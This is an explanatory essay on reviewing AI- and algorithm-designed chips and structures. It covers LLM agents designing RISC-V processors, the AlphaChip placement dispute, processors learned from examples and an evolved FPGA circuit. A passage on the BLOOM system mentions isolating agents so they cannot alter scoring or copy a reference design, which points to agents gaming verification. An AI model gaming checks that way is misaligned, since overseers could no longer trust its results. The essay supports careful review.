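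Mohammed reports two simple processors. One ran on an FPGA board, and the other, a 32-bit design similar to RISC-V, got as far as synthesis. The agent designed single modules well but was poor at keeping them consistent with each other. Its instruction decoder and execution unit used different codes for the same instructions, its memory modules had mismatched widths, and it left out synchronisation logic that a person had to add.

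Both processors had also passed their tests without any program in their instruction memory, because the tests fed instructions in from outside. More width mismatches showed up when the engineer supplied the missing file and prepared the design for the board. Mohammed doesn't count the approvals, rejections or manual edits, so the study shows what kinds of fault people dealt with but not how much reviewing it took.

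In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, from October 2026, the person had a more distant role. They set goals, approved work, suggested directions such as out-of-order execution, and decided when to stop. The agents developed a very simple core into one that can handle three instructions at once and runs at 130 MHz on an FPGA.

The records for three changes that went into the final processor contain 11 messages from the human to the coordinating agent. That agent issued 18 tasks and 24 reviews, and the agents under it produced 29 candidate designs and ran 115 simulations. The records are incomplete, and the study doesn't report whether any of the 11 messages corrected a fault. Final acceptance required a frozen version of the code and matching output from a full-length simulation and two separate runs on the board.

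The long runs revealed that one candidate, which used fewer clock cycles than its predecessor in a test of 10 iterations, used almost 10% more over 8,000. The implementing agent rejected it based on two board runs, more than three hours before the full simulation confirmed the result. Another agent traced the slowdown to iteration 238, when a unit that predicts whether a load must wait entered a state it couldn't leave. This resembles the crossing's dead state, except that the processor kept producing correct results, only more slowly.

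*From Seed to BLOOM* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026), published in November, removed people from approving individual changes. Its agents started from BOOM, an open processor that researchers have developed for more than a decade. Some agents propose improvements to parts such as the branch predictor, and others write them into the RTL. A fixed program then runs short instruction tests and 128 excerpts from SPEC CPU2017, a standard set of demanding programs. Failures go back to a debugging agent. Designs that pass go into a database, and the program picks the best performers as starting points for the next round.

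The agents can't see inside or alter the scoring environment. *CHIA* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026), which presents the framework behind the system, explains that verification is hard to enforce when an agent runs the entire process. The framework lets a program start the checks and keeps agents in separate containers, so an agent can't, for instance, find and copy a reference design.

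The resulting processor, BLOOM, completed the full integer benchmarks, which took more than 30 trillion instructions. Cui and colleagues estimate that it runs at 2.34 times the speed of the original and takes up 33% more area, based on simulated performance and a clock rate estimated for an old 130-nanometre process.

People still made some important decisions. At first, the system optimized only the number of instructions per clock tick. One design improved this by 74%, but its slowest path became 2.5 times as long, so the slower clock it required would have more than cancelled the gain. The team then changed the goal to actual running time. People also had to help with a few difficult bugs that the longest benchmark runs exposed.

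Cui and colleagues describe tests of function, speed and area but none for leaks of secret data, so the acceptance rule could not penalize a change that introduced a leak. Several accepted changes add prediction or prefetching, the kind of feature behind the Spectre flaw, so a security reviewer would want to read them before anyone manufactured the chip.

None of the three studies varied the amount of human review on the same task, so they can't show how much the reviewers contributed. But in all three, important faults passed the smaller tests and appeared only when somebody ran a complete program, a longer one or a fuller set of measurements. Approval of a module based on its own tests should be provisional until the whole design has run.

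### Engineering without a standard design code

A reviewer of Verilog can read the design as text and check it with software. Mechanical and building engineers more often exchange 3D models, which show where parts are but may not record how the designer intended them to relate. For example, collision-detection software will flag a pipe that passes through a wall, whether the designer planned an opening there or made a mistake.

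*Engineering as Code* (Song, September 2026) argues that this, more than weak models or difficult physics, is the main reason AI lags behind in physical engineering. Code, mathematics and chip layout have structured forms that software can check quickly, so an AI system can try something, find out at once whether it failed, and learn from the result. A building model doesn't provide such rapid feedback.

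Song proposes a text-based design language with separate files for what each part is, how parts fit together and where they go. For an equipment rack, one file can record how much power a server draws, and another can record which power unit feeds it. A 12-line rule then adds up the loads and compares the total with the unit's limit. With a geometric model, software would first have to infer from names and positions which server belongs to which rack.

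Song's direct evidence is a prototype with three sample designs: telecom racks, a containerised data centre and a keyboard. Song put 15 faults into the rack design, including overloaded power units and incompatible connectors, and the checker found all of them in under 200 milliseconds with no false alarms. That is a good result for a small test, but the checker already had rules for the kinds of fault Song chose, so the test doesn't show what share of real design errors the rules would catch.

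The output from the unaltered rack design also needs careful reading. It includes a warning that the gap between two racks is minus 600 millimetres, when the rule requires at least 600. A negative gap means that the racks overlap or that there is an error in the coordinates or the calculation. Song describes it only as an aisle below the required width.

Song's broader claim, that representation is the main obstacle, rests on analogy. Song has yet to report the planned experiments, in which agents would design with and without feedback from the checker. Even a clear benefit would show only that the feedback helps. To establish the broader claim, Song would also have to compare the feedback with other kinds of help, such as better physical data or access to simulation.

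There is a good case that physics and missing data matter more. Adding up electrical loads takes only arithmetic, but working out whether a beam will buckle requires a physical model, material properties and a realistic estimate of the loads. Song's own scheme leaves precise geometry, physical simulation and expert approval to later stages outside the checker. Describing a design in a text file also doesn't supply missing data, such as soil measurements that nobody took.

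Chip design offers some evidence against Song's ranking. It has had a checkable design language for decades, yet Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining failures mainly to gaps in what models learned in training, and note that far less RTL than ordinary software is available online. BLOOM's agents had excellent representations and tools but no data on a modern 16-nanometre process, because the manufacturer's terms kept that data confidential. When the researchers synthesised the design for that process, its slowest path was about 14% longer than the original processor's.

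A text-based design language would still be useful for structural review, regardless of how the lack of one ranks among the obstacles. For the crossing's roadside cabinet, software could use it to detect that the controller and the monitor share a fuse. Whether the signal posts will stand up in a gale, however, depends on the wind, the steel and the ground beneath them.

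## Reviewing the physical design before it is built

The physical review is usually the last point at which fixing a mistake takes only design time. Wong and colleagues put the wait for the first chips at 8 to 12 weeks after the layout goes to the foundry, and the first version rarely goes into production. Some later repairs are cheaper than others. A logic repair that uses the spare gates designers leave on the chip needs new masks only for the lowest metal layer, but a timing repair may need a complete new set. For a bridge or a machine part, the cost of a mistake rises just as sharply once somebody orders the steel or cuts the mould.

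### Checking a chip layout

A *design-rule check* compares every shape in the layout with the foundry's limits, such as the minimum width of a wire and the minimum gap between two wires. A pass means that the foundry should be able to print the shapes, but they may still form the wrong circuit. The *layout-versus-schematic comparison* checks for this. Software extracts a netlist from the shapes and compares it with the netlist from synthesis. If two wires touch by accident, or a wire has a gap in it, the netlists differ.

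Timing analysis adds up the delays between one register and the next. Suppose the clock ticks every nanosecond. A signal takes 0.08 nanoseconds to leave the first register and 0.75 to cross the gates and wires, and it must be steady for 0.05 nanoseconds before the next tick. The total is 0.88, which leaves 0.12 nanoseconds of *slack*. On a chip with slow transistors and a low supply voltage, the first two delays might be 25% longer. The total is then 1.09 nanoseconds, the slack is minus 0.09, and the second register may store the wrong value. Engineers add up the negative slacks across the chip to get the *total negative slack*.

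Engineers repeat the timing analysis at many *corners*, which are combinations of manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature. Wong and colleagues give the example of a 0.75-volt supply with corners at 0.675 and 0.825 volts. Consumer chips might have to work from 0 to 105°C, and chips for cars from −40 to 125°C. The corners where signals travel fastest matter too, because a signal that arrives too early can replace the old value before the next register has stored it. Slowing the clock can fix a late signal but not an early one. A reviewer should ask which corners the team ran and which paths it told the software to ignore.

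Power analysis checks that enough voltage reaches the gates. If the supply wiring has a resistance of 5 milliohms and the chip draws 10 amperes, the wiring loses 50 millivolts and the gates get 0.70 volts. If a burst of activity doubles the current, they get 0.65 volts, which is below the lowest voltage in the timing analysis. The result therefore depends on how busy the engineers assumed the chip would be. The analysis also checks for electromigration, in which current gradually moves the metal in a wire until the wire breaks or touches another.

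AI agents can run much of this software. Zang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* that this doesn't leave the result to chance, because the agent only proposes changes and conventional software accepts or rejects them. This is a good argument for anything the software checks, but if the agent also chose which corners to check and left one out, the software won't catch a failure there.

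### Loads, meshes and supports

A structural reviewer starts with the *load cases*, the combinations of forces that a design must withstand. For a signal post at the pedestrian crossing, these forces might come from a gale, ice on the signal head and a technician's ladder.

In the gale, wind at 35 metres a second exerts a pressure of ½ × 1.25 × 35², or about 766 pascals, where 1.25 is the density of air in kilograms per cubic metre. On a signal head with an area of 0.5 square metres and a drag factor of 1.3, the force is about 500 newtons. The head is 3.5 metres up, so the bending moment at the base is 1,750 newton-metres. In a steel tube 114 millimetres across with a 4-millimetre wall, this causes a peak stress of about 48 megapascals, roughly a fifth of what ordinary structural steel can take before it bends permanently.

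The post also has a small door near the base for access to the cables. The formula for a plain tube doesn't cover the corners of this opening, but *finite-element analysis* does. Software divides the post into thousands of small elements and solves Ku = f, where f is the list of forces, K describes how stiff the elements are and how they connect, and u is how far each point moves. It then calculates the stresses from the movements.

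The calculated stress depends on the mesh, the pattern of elements. Suppose the stress at a corner of the door is 120 megapascals with 10-millimetre elements, 150 with 5-millimetre elements and 157 with 2.5-millimetre elements. The result changes much less with the second refinement than with the first, so the mesh is probably fine enough. If the figures were 120, 170 and 240, the model would probably have a perfectly sharp corner, where the calculated stress keeps rising as the elements shrink. The designer would have to model the real, slightly rounded corner.

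Even with a good mesh, the model's supports may be wrong. With the base held rigid, the model shows the wind moving the signal head by about 16 millimetres, but if the foundation tilts by one degree in soft ground, the head moves another 61 millimetres. The rigid model can't predict this extra movement at any mesh size. A reviewer can at least check that the forces at the supports balance the wind, and that the stress away from the door is close to the hand calculation.

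Missing load cases are more dangerous when software optimises the shape, because the software removes steel wherever the listed loads don't need it, including steel that would have held the technician's ladder. A heavier conventional post might have held the ladder even with that load missing from the list. Ryan McClelland, who uses generative design software for spacecraft structures at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, has said that the algorithm can make structures too thin and that a person needs to look at them.

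A strong shape may also be impossible to make. A welder needs room to reach the joint, and a 3D-printed part needs openings to let out loose powder. If the factory dips the signal post in molten zinc to prevent rust, the post needs drainage holes, and the stress model has to include them.

### Physical tests and inspection

A prototype test shows whether the model's predictions were right. Engineers could test the post by pulling the signal head sideways with 750 newtons, one and a half times the wind force. The rigid model predicts that the head will move about 24 millimetres. If it moves 40 millimetres and springs back, the post has passed a strength test, but the model is wrong about something, perhaps the foundation. Its predictions for untested loads are then doubtful too.

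Inspection checks whether the factory made what the drawing shows. Even if the prototype's weld is sound, the twentieth post could have a cracked one. Chip makers test every chip for the same reason. They also run chips hot to expose early failures. This typically takes 72 to 168 hours, according to Wong and colleagues, and up to 1,000 hours for uses such as cars and aircraft.

In June 2024, LEAP 71, an engineering company in Dubai, tested a small rocket engine at a British site. The company's software, Noyron, designed the engine, which was printed in copper. Noyron generates shapes from coded engineering rules and physical models and is not a language model. By the company's account, the engine burned kerosene and liquid oxygen, produced about 5 kilonewtons of thrust and completed a 12-second firing.

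The test is much better evidence than a simulation would be that the engine can start and survive the heat for 12 seconds. It provides little evidence about wear over many starts or hidden defects in the next copy. A company announcement is a poor substitute for a test record. To approve the design for use, a reviewer would need the measured pressures and temperatures next to the predictions, the inspection results for the printed part, and a list of faults and the changes made after them.

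### One wire in the crossing's cabinet

Suppose the structural reviewer of the crossing noticed that the controller and the monitor shared a fuse, and had the designer give each board its own fuse and power unit. The lamps have a third fuse. The netlist for the cabinet now contains this line:

```
net MAINS: inlet, fuse_controller, fuse_monitor, fuse_lamps
```

The line records that the four points are connected but not how the wires run between them. To save wire, the designer runs one wire from the inlet to the controller's fuse and a short link from there to the monitor's fuse. The controller and the monitor are separate in the behavioural and structural descriptions, but both boards now lose power if the first wire breaks.

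A complete break leaves the crossing dark, but a loose connection could be worse because the power may repeatedly cut out and return. The controller might then restart with both greens on while the monitor that should detect this fault is still starting up.

The earlier checks don't find the problem. The no-conflict and sixty-second rules don't cover power. The layout matches the netlist, because separate wires and a shared wire form the same net. The wires are thick enough, and the cabinet works on the test bench.

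A reviewer can find the fault by tracing each board's supply back to the inlet on the wiring drawing and marking everything the two routes share. A technician can also find it by disconnecting one wire at a time and watching what stops working. Running a separate wire from the inlet to each fuse would fix the fault. A spring-loaded relay that switches to flashing amber whenever the monitor loses power would also help. The specification should state that no single broken wire may disable both boards, or the next layout could repeat the mistake. The boards would still share the inlet, and removing that dependence would take a backup battery.

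### AlphaChip and the evidence for a better layout

Sign-off checks can show that a layout is acceptable, but not that an AI system produces better layouts than other methods. There has been a long dispute over that kind of claim about Google's AlphaChip. In June 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their system could arrange a chip's large components, called *macros*, in under six hours, with results that matched or beat those of human designers on all key measures. They tested it on five blocks of Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an AI chip.

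The system uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trying actions and receiving a score. It places the macros one at a time on a grid. Simpler software then positions clusters of small cells around them and calculates a *proxy cost*, a quick estimate of the layout's quality:

proxy cost = wirelength + ½ density + ½ congestion

Each term is a scaled estimate, and a lower total gives a better score. Before working on a new chip, the system can train on other designs, which is called pre-training.

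The first objection concerned the baselines, the methods Google compared against. One was *simulated annealing*, an older method that makes random changes to a layout and accepts some bad ones early on to avoid getting stuck. Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, argues that Google used a weak version of it. He also says that Google gave RePlAce, an academic placement program, clusters of cells although it was built to handle individual cells, and didn't describe the skill or effort of the human designers. A second group at Google had compared AlphaChip with a stronger version of annealing in 2022 and found that annealing usually did better. Google did not approve that study for publication.

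Outsiders also lacked the data and code to repeat the work. The *Nature* paper promised code on reasonable request, and Google released a version in January 2022, but *Communications of the ACM* reported more than a year later that important parts were still missing. Google kept the TPU blocks secret. Markov points out that Google's method started from positions supplied by a commercial design tool, a step the original paper left out.

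Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, rebuilt the missing parts and tested the system on public designs. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the critics had not run the method as *Nature* described it. They said the critics had, among other things, done no pre-training, used too little computing power and tested on older chip processes.

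Those were reasonable objections to the first version of the study. For the updated version, which a journal accepted in December 2025 after peer review, Cheng and colleagues used the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024. They also doubled the training, ran about ten times as many data-collection jobs and added designs for a 7-nanometre research process. The table gives their results for that process after full placement and routing. Each cell shows the wire length in metres, then the total negative slack in nanoseconds, without its minus sign. Lower is better for both.

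| Design | AlphaChip, pre-trained | Simulated annealing | Cadence's commercial tool | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 1.01; 105 | 0.89; 141 | 0.84; 146 | 1.18; 82 |
| BlackParrot | 8.88; 1,449 | 7.27; 425 | 6.10; 240 | 6.52; 357 |
| MemPool Group | 27.21; 629 | 26.90; 941 | 23.26; 225 | 24.57; 193 |

AlphaChip beat annealing on timing in two of these three designs, but timing varies greatly between runs. Annealing's figure of 141 nanoseconds for Ariane was the worst of ten runs with different random starting values, and the average was 94. Three AlphaChip runs without pre-training, all with the same starting value, ranged from 164 to 355. A reviewer shouldn't accept a timing advantage based on one run of each method. Wirelength varied much less, so annealing's wirelength advantage on Ariane is more convincing.

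The methods also needed very different amounts of computing time. For BlackParrot in an older manufacturing process, AlphaChip used the equivalent of 21,507 processor-hours, annealing used 896, and Cadence's tool used fewer than three.

The study also shows why a reviewer needs final measurements. Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 AlphaChip layouts by proxy cost and by final results. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, was 0.40 for wirelength but only 0.09 for total negative slack. The proxy was clearly a poor guide to which of these layouts would have the best timing, although all 30 already had a low proxy cost, which tends to weaken a correlation. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) adds that a good placement also depends on factors such as power delivery, and favours learning the score from human experts'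 layouts.

The critics' study has limits too. Cheng and Kahng helped create RePlAce, one of the programs that Google claimed to beat. The test may also favour Cadence's tool, because Cadence's synthesis software prepared each netlist around that tool's own macro placement, though this wouldn't explain annealing's results. The main comparison leaves out a newer option in Google's code that uses another program to place the small cells. Without the TPU blocks, nobody outside Google can test whether AlphaChip does better on the designs it was made for.

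Google's strongest evidence for AlphaChip is that the company uses it. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says that AlphaChip produced layouts for three generations of TPUs, and Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* also mentions Google's Axion processors. This shows that the layouts were good enough to manufacture, but not that they were better than the alternatives. Google has published comparisons on TPU blocks with layouts from human designers and RePlAce, but outsiders can't repeat them because the blocks are secret. Markov suggests, as a possible explanation, that Google may have used AlphaChip on blocks that don't limit the chip's speed.

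*Nature* added a note in September 2023 warning readers that the claims were in question. Kahng retracted his favourable commentary in the journal. A year later *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum from Google with more detail on the method. According to Baxtel's *Google DeepMind refutes criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*, Google says the journal's investigation "found entirely in our favor". Markov's article also repeats fraud allegations from a former Google researcher's lawsuit, which Google calls baseless. The article now carries an expression of concern from its publisher, which is investigating the article's content and disclosures.

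By 2026 the two sides still hadn't agreed on a common test. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published independent reproduction of the *Nature* results. On the public evidence, the claim that AlphaChip beats the best earlier methods remains unproven, and the results on public designs count against it. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi told *Communications of the ACM* that people can't say Google's claims are wrong, but that Google could have published results on public benchmarks. Google could still do so without releasing any TPU designs. Its engineers could run AlphaChip on Cheng and colleagues' test designs and publish the code, every run and the final routed results.

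## Systems that skip the intermediate levels

To review a design's behaviour, structure or physical form, a person needs a readable description of it, and not all AI design systems produce one. In Mohammed's study, the agent wrote a blueprint and readable modules, and an engineer approved the repairs. BLOOM's agents also wrote ordinary RTL, but a program accepted or rejected their changes based on test results, so nobody had to read the changes. *Level-skipping systems* go straight from a requirement to a lower-level description and never produce a readable one.

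An unread description is still useful after a failure. If BLOOM turned out to leak secret data, a security engineer could open the code for its prefetcher and look for the change that caused the leak. With a system that skips the intermediate levels, the engineer would first have to work out what the parts are.

### A processor learned from examples

*Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (Cheng, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes a processor that software at the Chinese Academy of Sciences designed from examples of inputs and correct outputs. (Shuyao Cheng, the lead author, is not the Cheng who tested AlphaChip.) Some examples came from feeding random inputs to a simulator or an existing processor with the same instruction set, and others came from old test programs. Nobody wrote any RTL. The software had to find a circuit with 1,798 input bits and 1,826 output bits that gave correct outputs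 for both the examples and other inputs.

It did this by building a *Binary Speculation Diagram*, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the input bits, with a guess at the end of each branch. For one output bit, the method works as follows:

1. Guess that the output is always 0 or always 1, whichever is right more often.
2. Choose an input bit, xᵢ, and split the function in two: F(x) = (not xᵢ)·F(x | xᵢ = 0) + xᵢ·F(x | xᵢ = 1).
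3. Sample inputs for each half. If every sampled output is 0, label that half "always 0" and stop. If every one is 1, label it "always 1" and stop.
4. If the outputs are mixed, split that half again on another bit.

F(x | xᵢ = 0) is the function with xᵢ fixed at 0. For any input, one of the two terms is zero, so the split is exact. Errors can come only from the guesses and a later step that merges similar branches.

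For example, the conflict detector in the crossing's monitor should output 1 only when vehicle green, v, and pedestrian green, w, are both on. With inputs drawn evenly at random, always outputting 0 is right 75% of the time. The program first splits the samples on v. When v is 0, every output is 0, so it stops splitting that branch. When v is 1, the outputs are mixed, so it splits again on w and gets 0 for w = 0 and 1 for w = 1. This gives the correct function, F = v·w.

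If the samples come from a crossing that works properly, the two greens never come on together, so every sample gives 0 and the program stops at its first guess. The resulting monitor agrees with every example but never intervenes.

Each split can double the number of branches, so the program chooses the bit that reduces errors the most and merges branches that give the same results on the samples. For a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, this produces 139 nodes, compared with about 65,536 for random splits without merging. The processor needed about a million nodes.

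Merging has the same weakness as guessing, because two functions that differ only on a rare input look identical. Cheng and colleagues allowed up to a million samples per node for these comparisons. If a difference appears only when 20 particular bits are all 1, a million random samples will miss it 39% of the time. With 30 bits, they will almost always miss it. Examples from hand-written test programs help, because people wrote those programs to reach unusual cases.

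The paper proves that the chance of an error rate above δ is at most T/(Kδ), where T is the number of merging stages and K is the number of samples. This limit approaches zero as K grows, but at the team's target error rate of 10⁻¹³, a million samples give a limit of ten million for a single stage. That is uninformative, because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the limit to 5% would take 2×10¹⁴ samples. The real error rate may be far lower than the formula allows, but the proof doesn't establish that.

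### The chip and the claims about it

The software produced the processor core in under five hours on 68 servers. Cheng and colleagues compare this with about 5,000 hours of human work on a core with the same behaviour. The five hours exclude the rest of the chip and its layout, and the comparison leaves out other people's earlier work on the simulator, the existing processors and the test programs.

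Commercial tools then turned the result into a layout, and the team sent it for manufacture on a 65-nanometre process in December 2021. The chip ran at 300 MHz, started Linux and performed about as well as Intel's 80486SX from 1991. The Institute of Computing Technology's *Breakthroughs in the State Key Laboratory of Processors* (2024), which calls the processor Enlightenment-1, reports that it has more than 4 million logic gates. An Intel 486 has the equivalent of about 300,000, so the learned design used roughly 13 times as many gates for similar performance.

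A design file can be written in a readable language and still be hard to understand. The team's software wrote out a Verilog file for this processor node by node. A reviewer can open it, but it records only a very long series of splits. The logic for one output bit in one group takes 33,224 gates.

Cheng and colleagues also say that the method discovered the von Neumann architecture, the standard organisation of a computer, without help. Their evidence is that the early splits form a control unit and that later branches contain an arithmetic unit, an instruction decoder and other familiar parts. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the examples already had separate bits for the instruction, the registers and the program counter (the address of the current instruction). The bits that specify the operation also affect the output more than most others, so a program that picks the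 most informative bit would tend to start with them. People labelled the parts afterwards, and a region labelled "the arithmetic unit" may also do other things.

The paper's other headline figure is a search space of 10 to the power of 10⁵⁴⁰ possible circuits, which it offers as a measure of difficulty. The figure counts every possible table of inputs and outputs. By the same method, a circuit with ten inputs and one output has 2¹⁰²⁴ candidates, more than the 10³⁰⁰ the paper gives for drug molecules, although 1,024 examples would fully specify the circuit's behavior.

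*QiMeng-CPU-v2* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, added a learned predictor that supplies an instruction's predicted result before the instruction has finished, so that several instructions can run at once. The new processor has about 17 million gates, runs about 380 times as fast as Enlightenment-1 on a standard benchmark, and is comparable to Arm's Cortex-A53, a commercial design from the 2010s. It has run Linux on an FPGA, and the team was preparing a 28-nanometre chip.

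In *QiMeng*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025) plan a broader system based on language models, in which one loop divides a chip into modules and another writes, tests and repairs each module. The group built the best-known processor designed without the intermediate levels, and now plans to bring some of those levels back. They say the work is still in the first of three phases.

However, ignoring module boundaries can improve performance. The Institute of Computing Technology describes a method that analyses how data passes between individual gates instead of whole modules. It improved performance by 1.57 times on average and in some cases beat human pipeline designs, with 31% more throughput.

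### Radio circuits on a grid

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University skipped a different level. In a December 2024 *Nature Communications* paper, the group designed the metal structures that carry high-frequency signals on a wireless chip. Human designers normally combine familiar shapes, such as coils and transmission lines. The Princeton software instead divides the area into small squares and makes each one metal or leaves it empty. A 25×25 grid has 2⁶²⁵ possible patterns, or about 10¹⁸⁸.

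Simulating the electromagnetic behaviour of even one pattern is slow, so the group trained a neural network on simulated patterns to estimate the result quickly. A search program used these estimates to improve the pattern. The group then checked the chosen designs with a full simulation, and manufactured and measured some circuits. The patterns look almost random to a person. Some of the designs contained elements that didn't work, and Sengupta said human designers still had to correct such mistakes.

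### A circuit that depended on unconnected parts

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) gives the clearest case of a design whose behaviour can't be explained from its wiring diagram. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved the circuit on a 100-cell corner of an FPGA. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and which neighbours supplied its inputs. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock or timing components, and each cell responded within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones alternated.

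Thompson started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played the tones and scored the difference between the average output voltages. It kept the best string and produced 49 others by combining and altering the higher-scoring ones. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held their outputs at constant values, one after another, and kept each change that did no harm. This left 32 working cells. Some of them had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well without them. Holding one such cell constant made the circuit perform much worse, although the cell's output was connected to nothing. Thompson suggests that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

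A list of the cells and wires would therefore have been correct but incomplete. The layout-versus-schematic comparison described earlier would have shown no errors in it, and an engineer who rebuilt only the connected part would have got a worse circuit.

The circuit also depended on the temperature and on its location on the chip. It evolved within five degrees of 31°C and worked perfectly in that range. At 23.5°C and at 43°C, the output briefly jumped to the wrong voltage for one of the tones. When Thompson moved the best design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another design in the final population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations restored full performance. Thompson proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, but didn't promise that this would work.

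Thompson explains that engineers normally avoid such designs because designing one on paper would mean tracking equations for every interaction between the pieces of metal, oxide and silicon. Engineers instead divide a system into parts, restrict how the parts affect each other, and repeat this at higher levels. On this account, the readable levels exist because of the restrictions. Removing the restrictions lets a circuit use physical effects that designers usually suppress. Thompson thinks this one used much less silicon than a human design would have, though he concedes that a brilliant designer might prove him wrong.

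### How much testing it takes

With no intermediate description, the reviewer has the finished design and its test results. Simple probability shows how far these go. Suppose a processor gets each instruction wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it completes n instructions without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 10⁻¹³, the test must be long enough that a processor with exactly that error rate would pass only 5% of the time:

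(1 − 10⁻¹³)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 10⁻¹³) ≈ 3×10¹³

Cheng and colleagues set a target of 30 trillion instructions with no errors, based on Intel's testing of the Pentium 4. Intel ran a billion tests of 10,000 instructions each. QiMeng-CPU-v2 reports correct results on more than 10¹² instructions.

| Instructions without an error | Highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence | Chance that a processor with an error rate of 10⁻¹³ passes |
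|---|---|---|
| 10¹², as for QiMeng-CPU-v2 | 3×10⁻¹² | 90% |
| 10¹³, as many as Intel ran | 3×10⁻¹³ | 37% |
| 3×10¹³ | 10⁻¹³ | 5% |

An error rate of 10⁻¹³ isn't very low. At 300 MHz and one instruction per clock tick, it means a wrong result about every nine hours.

A finished chip at that speed could run all 30 trillion instructions in 28 hours. A simulator running 10,000 instructions a second would need about 95 years, and an FPGA would take a time between the two. This kind of evidence is therefore quickest to gather after tape-out, when a fault costs the most to fix.

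The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent and come from the same mix of situations as real use. Running one loop a billion times provides little more evidence than running it a few times. Real use can also include someone looking for the rare input that fails, and an average over ordinary programs doesn't measure how hard that input is to find.

Tests that helped to shape a design are also no longer an independent sample. In Cheng, Jin and colleagues' *Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples*, the peer-reviewed version of the work, the software responds to a failed test by sampling more examples and updating the circuit until it passes enough tests, for instance a billion. This is a sensible way to improve a circuit, but the count of passed tests should restart from zero, with new tests, after the last repair.

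Formal proof would avoid the sampling problem. The 2023 paper says the team could not use formal methods because they need a formal specification, and the team had only examples. That limit came from how the team chose to set up the problem, since formal specifications of the RISC-V instruction set exist. The peer-reviewed version adds that *SAT solvers*, programs that look for inputs that make a logical formula true, can check every part of a Binary Speculation Diagram. The diagram is exact logic, so a solver can work on it even though a person can't read it, but someone still has to write down what the solver should prove.

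### Trust in parts and their descriptions

A broader argument against relying on tests starts with how engineers come to trust complicated things. They build something, then rearrange it into parts that each have a short description. A useful description is simple enough to keep in mind and accurate enough not to seriously mislead someone who relies on it. Each part is made of smaller parts with their own descriptions, joined by a limited amount of logic. A reviewer can then check a large design in small steps by comparing each description with the level below.

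Automated search produces candidate designs, scores them and keeps the best. Most workable designs lack clearly separated parts, so the search will usually end up with one of these unless the score rewards clear separation. The reviewer can then only test the design as a whole, from the outside. According to the argument, this is acceptable for simple objects but not for an aircraft or a processor.

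Thompson's circuit fits this account well. But the results of search need not be as shapeless as the argument implies. Evolution does not select animals for being easy to explain, yet they have hearts, bones and stomachs with recognisable functions.

Language-model agents are a harder case. Training produces them by a search that adjusts a model's numbers to improve a score, but they write code with modules, names and comments, presumably because they learned from code that people had organised. Automated design can therefore be readable, but the agents don't guarantee that their descriptions are accurate. The modules of Mohammed's processor looked sensible, but anyone who trusted their names would have missed the mismatched instruction codes. Agents can easily produce simple descriptions, but reviewers still have to check that they are true.

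Engineers also accept many parts without knowing what is inside. The designer of the crossing's cabinet can choose a relay because the manufacturer tested hundreds of them for a million operations. This works because the relay has one input, does one thing and usually wears out in familiar ways.

Princeton's metal patterns have some of the same advantages. A pattern on its own has no memory or program. At a given frequency, the main things that matter are how much of a signal entering at one connection comes out at each of the others, and with what delay. An instrument can quickly measure both across the whole frequency range. Reviewers would also want to know about heat, manufacturing variation and interference with neighbouring parts, but they could measure those too. Measurements of a processor with 1,798 input bits can cover far less of its behaviour. How much a reviewer needs to understand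 about a part therefore depends on how much of its real use can be covered by measurement.

### What high-reliability engineering asks for

Steven Byrnes, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, describes how engineers build products that have to work the first time. They know exactly what the product should do in every situation that matters, and which temperatures, vibrations, loads and attacks it must survive. Their models connect the tolerances of components to the performance of the whole product, and firmly predict that it will work.

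Engineers then use tests to check the models. A test that ends in "pass" shows only that one attempt succeeded. Byrnes's colleagues designed their tests to produce a lot of data, so that any mismatch with the predictions could reveal something the models had left out. They built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere, and it worked even though they couldn't test it there beforehand.

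Byrnes says he isn't really an expert on the subject. He worked at an engineering research company from 2015 to 2021, mostly on early designs, and saw this practice up close but didn't do it himself. His essay is about advanced AI, where he thinks nobody yet knows how to meet these standards, though he takes it for granted that engineers can meet them for sensors and bridges.

His central point is that understanding matters most when a system is used in conditions that differ from the test. His example is a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but may fail at once in cold rain. Thompson's circuit is a real case. Testing it on another million tones at 31°C would not have shown how it would behave at 43°C, and there was no model to predict this.

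By this standard, the Princeton patterns do better than their appearance suggests. Nobody can name their parts, but electromagnetic simulation can predict how a pattern will behave, including the effect of metal made slightly too wide at the factory. An engineer can compare the prediction with the measurement across the full frequency range. An unreadable shape with a good predictive model may deserve more trust than a tidy shape that lacks one.

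### Remedies and their costs

Nobody appears to have compared the possible remedies on the same design, so their relative costs are partly a matter of judgment.

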